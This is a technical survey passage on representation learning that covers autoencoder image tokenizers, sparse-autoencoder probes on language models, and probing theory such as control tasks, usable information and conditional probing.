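A representation autoencoder (RAE) uses the frozen features of a vision model as the code and trains only a decoder. *DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a linear-probe accuracy of 84.5% and an rFID of 0.49 for an RAE built on DINOv2. The accuracy is the same as DINOv2's own, as expected, since the features are the code.

The RAE's rFID suggests better reconstructions than SD-VAE's, which is listed at 0.87, but rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio does, and the RAE scored 19.2 decibels to SD-VAE's 24.4, which corresponds to roughly 3.3 times as much squared pixel error for the RAE. The RAE's pictures looked realistic as a set, but their colours shifted and they lost fine detail.

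Jia and colleagues attribute this to the deep layers of DINO, which discard much of the colour and texture. In their test, more than doubling the size of the decoder raised the signal-to-noise ratio only from 19.44 to 19.56 decibels. They then added features from a shallow layer of DINO to the code. The resulting tokenizer had a probe accuracy of 85.0%, an rFID of 0.28 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.1 decibels.

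These tokenizers reconstruct images well and keep label information largely because their codes are very large. The RAE has 768 numbers at each of 256 positions, or 196,608, as many as the image has colour values. DINO-Tok's code has 212,992 numbers. This agrees with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that the two objectives can coexist when the code is large enough.

The conflict is easier to see in a smaller code. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignTok*, started from frozen DINOv2 features and trained an adapter to compress them to 32 numbers per position, together with a decoder. They then trained the entire tokenizer for better reconstruction, with a preservation loss that penalised the codes for moving away from their earlier values. Varying the weight of this loss gave the following results:

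| Weight of the preservation loss | rFID | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Linear-probe accuracy | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 26.3 | 9.5% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 25.6 | 35.1% | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 23.7 | 40.6% | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 22.6 | 40.9% | 2.59 |

Initially, raising the weight lowers reconstruction fidelity by 0.7 decibels and raises probe accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowers fidelity by another 1.1 decibels but raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. Chen, Bi and colleagues chose a weight of 1 and then trained the decoder alone in a final stage, which lowered the rFID from 0.36 to 0.26. The codes didn't change in that stage, so probe accuracy stayed at 35.1%. Part of the apparent conflict between fidelity and label information can therefore come from an undertrained decoder.

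Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, combined high fidelity with codes that a generator learns easily. They added noise to the codes during training and asked two auxiliary networks to recover DINOv2's features and the clean image from the noisy version. If a code has variance ν along some direction and a fraction t of noise replaces part of the signal, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in that direction is

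$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{(1-t)^2\,\nu}{t^2}$$

Information in high-variance directions survives the noise best, so the extra losses train the encoder to put useful information there. Diffusion models also tend to learn those directions first, and Yue and colleagues suggest that this is why their codes work well. With pixels, the images themselves determine which directions have high variance, so useful information cannot be moved into them.

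High variance and useful information coincide in the features of some vision models. In a version of DINO-Tok with discrete codes, Jia and colleagues kept only 32 of the 768 principal directions of DINO's deep features. The gFID (lower is better) was 7.25 with the 32 directions of highest variance, 11.30 with a random selection and 216.9 with the 32 of lowest variance. The variance argument therefore applies to pixels and need not hold for other inputs.

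Yue and colleagues judged the codes by generation instead of by linear probes. They trained the same text-to-image generator on each tokenizer's codes and averaged its scores on three benchmarks:

| Tokenizer | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Accuracy on small text | Average generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-VAE | 31.1 | 52.1% | 52.9 |
| VA-VAE | 26.3 | 7.1% | 61.7 |
| RoAR-VAE | 32.9 | 69.0% | 63.9 |

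FLUX.1-VAE, which comes from a commercial image generator, and VA-VAE showed the familiar trade-off, but RoAR-VAE did better than both on every measure. Its codes contain 32,768 numbers, four times as many as the 8,192-number format, which probably improves its fidelity. But code size doesn't explain its generation score, because the same architecture without the two extra losses scored only 50.5.

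The text column measures how accurately the reconstructions preserve a different label, the words visible in the picture. A linear probe predicted object class much better from VA-VAE's codes than from SD-VAE's, but VA-VAE's reconstructions made small text almost unreadable.

### Linear-probe accuracy and generation quality

Designers often cite linear-probe accuracy as evidence that a generator will learn the codes easily. Probe accuracy does distinguish the worst tokenizers from the better ones. In the AlignTok experiment, gFID and probe accuracy both improved up to a preservation weight of 1. Higher weights raised the accuracy further but made generation worse, perhaps because the codes had lost detail that the generator needed.

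Chen, Bi and colleagues also compared AlignTok with two versions of VA-VAE. They measured gFID without guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested class during sampling, so the figures are higher than those in the table above. The standard VA-VAE had a probe accuracy of 23.0% and a gFID of 7.79. A version with the same encoder architecture as AlignTok had an accuracy of 33.6% but a slightly worse gFID of 8.21. AlignTok's accuracy was only 1.5 points higher, at 35.1%, but its gFID was 4.05. Doubling AlignTok's code to 64 numbers per position raised the accuracy to 47.0% but worsened the gFID to 5.24.

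Probe accuracies from different papers aren't directly comparable. VA-VAE's accuracy was 23.0% in the same tests but 31.9% in the paper by Bi and colleagues, possibly because the probe setups differed.

In representation alignment, researchers train a diffusion model with an extra loss that pulls its internal features towards those of a pretrained vision encoder. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested 27 encoders as targets in *What matters for Representation Alignment*. They found that the correlation between an encoder's linear-probe accuracy and gFID, a measure of generated image quality, had an absolute value of only 0.26. The common assumption had been that encoders with higher linear-probe accuracy make better targets.

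Measures of spatial structure did much better, with correlations from 0.85 to 0.89 in absolute value. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. One measure is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of nearby patches minus the average for distant patches. A high value means that nearby patches have more similar vectors than distant ones, so the vectors contain information about where things are. Shuffling the patch vectors would not change the output of a linear probe applied to their average.

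PE-Core-G, an encoder with 1.88 billion parameters, had a probe accuracy of 82.8% and led to a gFID of 32.3. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller model derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks, had a probe accuracy of 53.1% but led to a better gFID of about 21. Because encoders differ in many ways, Singh and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They added a multiple of the vector that summarises the whole image to each of DINOv2's patch vectors. As they increased the multiple from 0 to 0.5, probe accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the gFID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

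This is good evidence that linear-probe accuracy can rise while a representation becomes less useful for generation. However, it concerns the features that guide the generator's training, not the tokenizer's own codes. The AlignTok comparisons are more direct evidence about those codes, but they cover far fewer models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers use autoencoders for another purpose, to break down the internal activations of language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from one layer of the model and computes

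$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while limiting how many entries are active. Unlike the codes discussed so far, z is much longer than its input, often with tens of thousands of entries or more, but only a small number are active at once. Researchers call the entries latents and hope that each one corresponds to a concept people can name, such as "mentions of living rooms".

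By the data processing inequality, neither z nor x̂ can contain more label information than x, but an SAE could still help a probe by making the label easier to extract. If one latent already represents the labeled concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should need fewer examples and be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes improves classification on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained five kinds of probe on the original activations, from logistic regression to an MLP. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the probe with the best validation score and measured its test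 AUC, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

The procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes generally did worse than logistic regression on the activations when some training labels were wrong or when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on test sentences translated into French, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase.

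A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest activation over all the tokens of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the competing probes still used only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks.

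Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, compared all three kinds of input on one task, the detection of harmful requests to a chat model. They tested the probes on new examples of the same kind and on a harder set with unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards:

| Input to the probe | Similar examples | Unfamiliar examples |
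|---|---|---|
| Original activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| SAE reconstructions | lower by 0.0018 | lower by 0.048 |
| About 20 sparse latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than activations |

A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. The loss was small on examples similar to the training data but more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar examples only to 0.039. An average reconstruction error, or even a probe's score on ordinary test data, can therefore hide the loss of information that matters under new conditions.

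Probes on the full sparse code tend to do much better than probes on a few latents. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports linear-probe accuracies on 100 image classes for SAEs trained on three vision models. Most accuracies were above 85% for the weakest model and above 90% for the other two. So the full code can retain most of the label information even if no single latent corresponds to the label.

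Better reconstruction does not necessarily improve probe accuracy. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a modified SAE that reconstructed a small language model's activations more accurately than the SAE it started from. Across eight tasks, linear probes on the full codes averaged 93.71% accuracy for the modified SAE and 93.69% for the original.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating a linear autoencoder's code, and rotating the decoder to match, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A linear probe on the full code can make the same predictions as before, but a probe on one coordinate may get worse. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 according to the label and another is unrelated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. After a 45-degree rotation, a probe on both coordinates is still perfect, but the best threshold on either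 one alone is right only 69% of the time. Sparsity rules out many such rotations in a real SAE, because mixing coordinates usually makes more of them active. The proof still shows that low reconstruction error isn't enough to establish that a concept has its own latent.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known features to check whether SAEs could recover them. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels similarly warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

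### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

Some researchers object that probing accuracy is the wrong test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted large errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, although no single SAE latent passed the validation criteria for the task. The paper argues that this is expected because a probe is trained on labels and can combine all 256 dimensions, whereas an SAE is trained without labels and is meant to isolate features that people can inspect. This argument is reasonable for someone exploring an unfamiliar model, but weaker for someone who already has labels and wants a detector.

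Others point out that the published experiments measured different things. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes beat their baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes used the whole dictionary of latents and information from many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues note that those baselines used only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing the disagreement to that difference alone, because the studies also chose different features and classifiers. It concludes that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other.

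The critics don't dismiss the method. Kantamneni and Engels think it is reasonable to work on more ambitious SAEs, as long as nobody confuses hope for future SAEs with belief in the current ones. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after their results, but they doubt that their test was decisive, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe.

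Both teams found SAEs useful for checking datasets. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have done well without detecting harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the probes they reported, so the linear probes also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the activations, though the researchers later found that logistic regression could also have identified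 the mislabelled examples.

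## How powerful a probe should be

On the codes of Seybold and colleagues' dueling model for Stochastic MNIST, a linear probe identified the digit 72% of the time and an MLP probe 91% of the time. Both probes received the same codes, so the difference comes from the probes. The higher score is evidence of label information in the code, because a probe can't find information that isn't there. But the same is true of a probe as large as an image classifier, and its score would hardly depend on the code. For example, an "encoder" that only rearranges an image's pixels in a fixed order loses no information, and a large enough network trained on enough rearranged images would learn to recognise the digits. The high score would reflect what the network had learned, even though the encoder had done nothing useful.

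In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe the general problem that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from any lossless code. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with text, and their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built a control task to match it:

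1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these random labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

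The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so one word's tag can't be predicted from another's. To succeed, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that didn't occur in training.

The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence. These are the results for the first of its two contextual layers:

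| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't help here. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, though it lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also helped at some settings. Even after this tuning, linear probes were the most selective.

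The probes' accuracies on the real task differ by half a point at most in the table, so selectivity here ranks them almost entirely by how poorly they memorise. Hewitt and Liang used the probes' mistakes to argue that this matters. The MLP probe often tagged the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, an error that the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, in a way that the linear probe couldn't.

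The extra power had a clearer benefit on a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time, and an MLP probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity, the figures were 91.0% and 92.8%. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so always choosing the most selective probe would miss it.

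In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the comparison in six languages on 25 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes predicted a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share). On average, linear probes were again more selective than MLP probes. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the lexeme, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that lexeme probes rely mostly on surface correlations.

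The lexeme result may follow from the design of the task. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe that can recognise the form can learn both the real labels and the random ones. Any vectors that identify the word should therefore give selectivity near zero, whether or not they also represent the lexeme in a more general way.

### The case for the best probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue against limiting the complexity of probes. They say the goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between code and label, so researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

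They also object to the control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a language problem. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

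But their own position has an awkward consequence, which they point out themselves. Suppose an encoder never gives two inputs the same code. Some function then recovers the input from the code, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

$$I(Y;X) \;\ge\; I(Y;Z) \;\ge\; I(Y;X)$$

The code therefore holds as much information about the label as the raw sentence does, whatever the encoder has learned. In an extreme example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), an encoder that assigns each sentence its own whole number ties with BERT, a widely used language model, on this measure. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the label, and leave the definition of "easily" to later work.

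The assumption that codes never coincide is realistic for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for text generators. If the initial weights are random and training is ordinary gradient descent, any two different prompts have different vectors at the last position with probability one. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same vector. Given the hidden vectors of one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts it was tested on.

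The argument doesn't apply to sampled codes from a VAE. The encoder adds noise, so different images can produce the same code, and the codes of two VAEs can hold different amounts of label information. A code with a rate of 1 nat cannot hold the 2.30 nats needed to identify a digit, however good the probe. Mutual information can rank such codes, and it makes sense to look for the best probe. It generally can't rank codes computed without noise, which include the layers of a language model and the mean codes of a VAE.

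### Gain over a word-type baseline

To put their estimates in context, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with vectors that ignore the sentence. A function c replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, taken from a standard collection called fastText. The gain is the label information that the replacement removes:

$$G = I(Y;Z) - I(Y;c(Z))$$

For each representation, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They did this in eleven languages, for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. Four of the languages show the range of the results:

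| Language | Words in the training data | Gain, parts of speech (bits) | Gain, dependency labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | about 300,000 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Finnish | about 160,000 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | about 38,000 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the label's entropy. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone nearly determines the label. On dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, by 1.2% of the label's entropy in Turkish and 12.2% in English.

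The true gain cannot be negative, because a contextual vector determines which word it belongs to, and replacing it with a vector for the word cannot add information about the label. The negative figures therefore mean that the probes on BERT's vectors were further from the best possible predictor than the probes on fastText's. Even the best of 50 MLP probes left an error large enough to reverse a comparison, which weakens the advice to rely on the strongest probe available.

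### Whether a code can contain random labels

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's worry by splitting a probe's cross-entropy into H(Y|Z) and a KL term for the probe's own error. In their reading, a low loss can mean either that the code contains a lot of information about the label or that the probe has learned the task well and made the KL term small. But a small KL term alone can't make the loss low, because H(Y|Z) remains. The KL term can still distort a comparison between two codes, as it did for BERT and fastText in Finnish.

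Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' gain when researchers measure both in cross-entropy. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz report that the criteria highly agree, and consider these correlations good because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. One could equally conclude that none of the criteria agreed much with any other.

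Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the code. A control task doesn't satisfy this, because each word keeps one random tag throughout, and a code that identifies the word therefore determines the tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption on GPT-2, once with its trained weights and once with random weights. If accuracy on random tags depended only on the probe, it would be the same both times:

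| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy fell for all three methods, so it also depends on the representation. Instead of training a separate classifier, the prompting method learns a prefix of 200 vectors that leads GPT-2 itself to produce the tag as its next token. Prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP probe and 40.8 for logistic regression. But with random weights, prompting tagged only 13.1% of words correctly on the real task, while the MLP probe reached 47.9%. Always choosing the most common tag gives 12.6%. By that test, prompting learned the least on its own, so two reasonable controls rank the same methods in opposite orders.

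Selectivity thus depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily the word can be identified from the code. Hewitt and Liang had noticed this when they compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe relies more on word identity there. A network with random weights, applied to ELMo's input vectors, reached 96.3% accuracy, which alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the random network's selectivity was only 20.6, well below the second layer's.

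Selectivity is a fair guide to which of two probes on the same code memorises more, but a difference in selectivity between two codes has several possible causes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes description length as a measure that needs no tuning for selectivity.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that includes both sides of the dispute. One first fixes a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. One then compares the lowest expected loss that the family can reach without the code and with it:

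$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y|Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[Z](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|Z)$$

Here f[Z] is the distribution over labels that the predictor f outputs when it receives the code, and f[∅] is its output when it doesn't. Xu and colleagues call the difference between the two entropies 𝒱-information, and it measures the usable information in the code. The family must include predictors that ignore the code, so that receiving the code never makes the best prediction worse. Linear probes meet this condition because a probe with all its weights at zero can still produce any set of class frequencies from its constants. For the same reason, H_𝒱(Y) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y) for linear probes.

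If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use only the strongest probe follows. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, a linear probe is the right choice, and an MLP probe would measure a different quantity. The definition also covers linear regression: when the label is a number and the predictors are Gaussians with a fixed variance and a mean linear in the code, usable information equals R², the share of variance explained, times the label's variance.

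In the earlier example, the code has two coordinates spread evenly around zero, and the label indicates whether their signs agree. The usable information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for the family of all predictors and exactly zero for linear probes. It is zero because no linear probe has a lower expected log loss than one that always gives each class a probability of 0.5, even though a line that cuts off one corner of the code space can classify slightly more than half of the codes correctly.

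How powerful a probe should be therefore depends on what one wants to know. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and they say the reasons for choosing it must come from outside the theory. Someone who plans to attach a linear classifier to the codes has such a reason to use linear probes. Without one, limiting the probe to linear functions can look arbitrary, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) object in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*.

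### Information that processing creates

Xu and colleagues use intercepted messages to illustrate how usable information differs from mutual information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could break the cipher. A realistic reader cannot break it, so if 𝒱 is a family of ordinary language-processing functions, the usable information is close to zero before decryption and substantial afterwards. Decryption therefore increases usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

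A neural network can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a layer takes the two coordinates from the earlier example and outputs their product. The product is positive when the signs agree and negative when they don't, so one threshold separates the classes. The information usable by linear probes rises from zero to 0.69 nats, while the mutual information stays at 0.69 nats.

A code cannot have more mutual information with the label than the raw input has, but it can have more usable information. To measure an encoder's contribution, one can train the same family of probes on the raw inputs and on the codes. The difference in usable information shows how much easier or harder the encoder has made the label to predict for that family. An encoder that only rearranges pixels would make no difference to a linear probe or a fully connected MLP probe, since both can do equally well with the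 pixels in any order.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also considers observers with limited computation and shows that computation can create information for them. However, it uses no label and measures how much structure such an observer could learn from the data as a whole.

### Estimating usable information

A restricted family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if every predictor's log-probabilities stay between −B and B, then an estimate from N examples satisfies

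$$\left|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\right| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The first term is four times the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit pure noise on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more flexible families. Memorisation thus enters the theory as a source of estimation error: a family that fits random labels easily needs more data before its scores can be trusted.

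The guarantee is loose in practice. Setting B = 5 keeps every predicted probability above 0.7%. With that setting, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, more than a tenth of the 2.30 nats in a digit label. Still, the guarantee limits the error in both directions, which no probe can do for mutual information. With enough data, a poor score from a weak probe shows that the information usable by that probe family is small, though the label information may still be present. Linear probes have the further advantage that their training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

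Usable information doesn't depend on the number of labelled examples, but real probes always have limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell revised their earlier framework for this reason. Their Bayesian mutual information measures how much information a predictor can extract after seeing a particular set of N examples. It can be negative, and processing the codes can raise it. As N grows, it approaches the mutual information if the probe family contains the true distribution. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for that family.

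In their experiments on English dependency labels, vectors from BERT and similar models made predictions worse when examples were very scarce, because the probes overfitted the high-dimensional vectors. FastText's vectors gave positive information even with so few examples. Too little data could also explain the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues had found for BERT, although, if so, even the 160,000 training words for Finnish were too few.

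### Why scores can peak in the middle layers

Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality the label information in a whole layer cannot increase with depth. But linear-probe scores often rise towards the middle of a network and then decline. Skean and colleagues, in *Layer by Layer* (2025), found that on nearly every task some intermediate layer of a language model beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through.

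Usable information, meaning the information a given probe can extract, may rise and then fall across a network's layers. Early layers may contain all the label information in a form that a linear probe can't use, and the next layers make it more accessible. Later layers may lose some of that information or put it back into a form that is hard for a linear probe to extract.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, tested this on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model. The task was to identify which of 76 words a speaker had said, using recordings in six languages. At each layer they compared a linear probe with a much stronger probe, made of all the remaining layers of XLS-R and trained further on the task. At five of the layers they also trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units. The linear probe's estimate of the label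 information peaked in the middle layers. The strongest probe gave the highest estimates, and the MLP probe's estimates fell in between. So the later layers still contained information about the word that the linear probe missed.

The shape of the curve also depended on the task. When the probes had to identify one of 99 speech sounds instead of a word, the linear probe's score didn't peak in the middle. The peak for words faded as Choi and colleagues dropped the rarer words, which left fewer classes and more examples of each. A peak therefore doesn't mark a fixed place where a network stores knowledge.

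The data processing inequality is also easy to misapply because it concerns the vectors at all positions of a layer taken together. Choi and colleagues averaged the vectors over time before probing, and other researchers probe the vector of a single word. A word's vector in one layer can draw on the vectors of other words in the layer below. Its mutual information with the label can therefore rise with depth, so some of the rise in probe scores may come from this added information rather than from greater accessibility.

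Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed every layer of 25 text models on 13 datasets. The best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs when they averaged the vectors of all words, and a late one in 66.8% when they used the vector of a special summary token. Across 383 comparisons on encoder models, the best layer beat the last by a modest 3.0 percentage points on average, and the last layer was the best in nearly a quarter of them.

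Linear probes often do better on the middle layers, and the reason is still unclear. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), existing theory explains why training would produce linear structure in the last layer, where the network itself applies a linear function and a softmax, but not why experiments find stronger linear structure in earlier layers.

### Conditional probing

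Part of the decline in probe scores at later layers may occur simply because those layers gradually lose the identity of each word. A network's first layer represents each word on its own, and the word is a strong clue to many labels. Losing that clue lowers probe scores even if the later layers keep all the information they have added from context.

Subtracting a baseline's score, as Pimentel and colleagues did with fastText, doesn't solve this. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, and the baseline contains only the first bit while the representation contains only the second. A probe can extract 1 bit from each, so the difference is zero, although the representation contains a bit that the baseline lacks.

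Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B together with the representation Z, and the other receives B together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\,|\,B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B,Z)$$

In the two-bit example, the first probe learns both bits and the second learns one, so the difference is correctly 1 bit. Information that the baseline already supplies doesn't affect the representation's score, whether or not the representation also contains it.

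Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes, using its input layer as the baseline. The figures are in bits:

| Label | Simple difference, layer 1 | Simple difference, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
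| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, which supports Hewitt and Liang's earlier guess that much of that lead came from the word's identity. But these margins are small, and the estimates contain errors of at least about 0.01 bits. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.01 bits below the simple difference, which should never happen, because adding the baseline to a probe's input can only lower the best achievable loss.

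The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its input layer. Measured by simple difference, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decline was mostly in information the input layer already supplied, and that the rest persisted much deeper into the network. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it changed nothing for named entities and sentiment.

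## The case for linear probes

The amount of usable information depends on which probes we allow, so we need a reason to allow only linear ones. The oldest reason, from Alain and Bengio, is based on the final layer of a classifier network, which is linear.

### The readout argument

The last step of an image classifier is a linear layer with a softmax, which is the same kind of function as a linear probe. Training therefore directly pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable just before this step. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well the same kind of step would work there.

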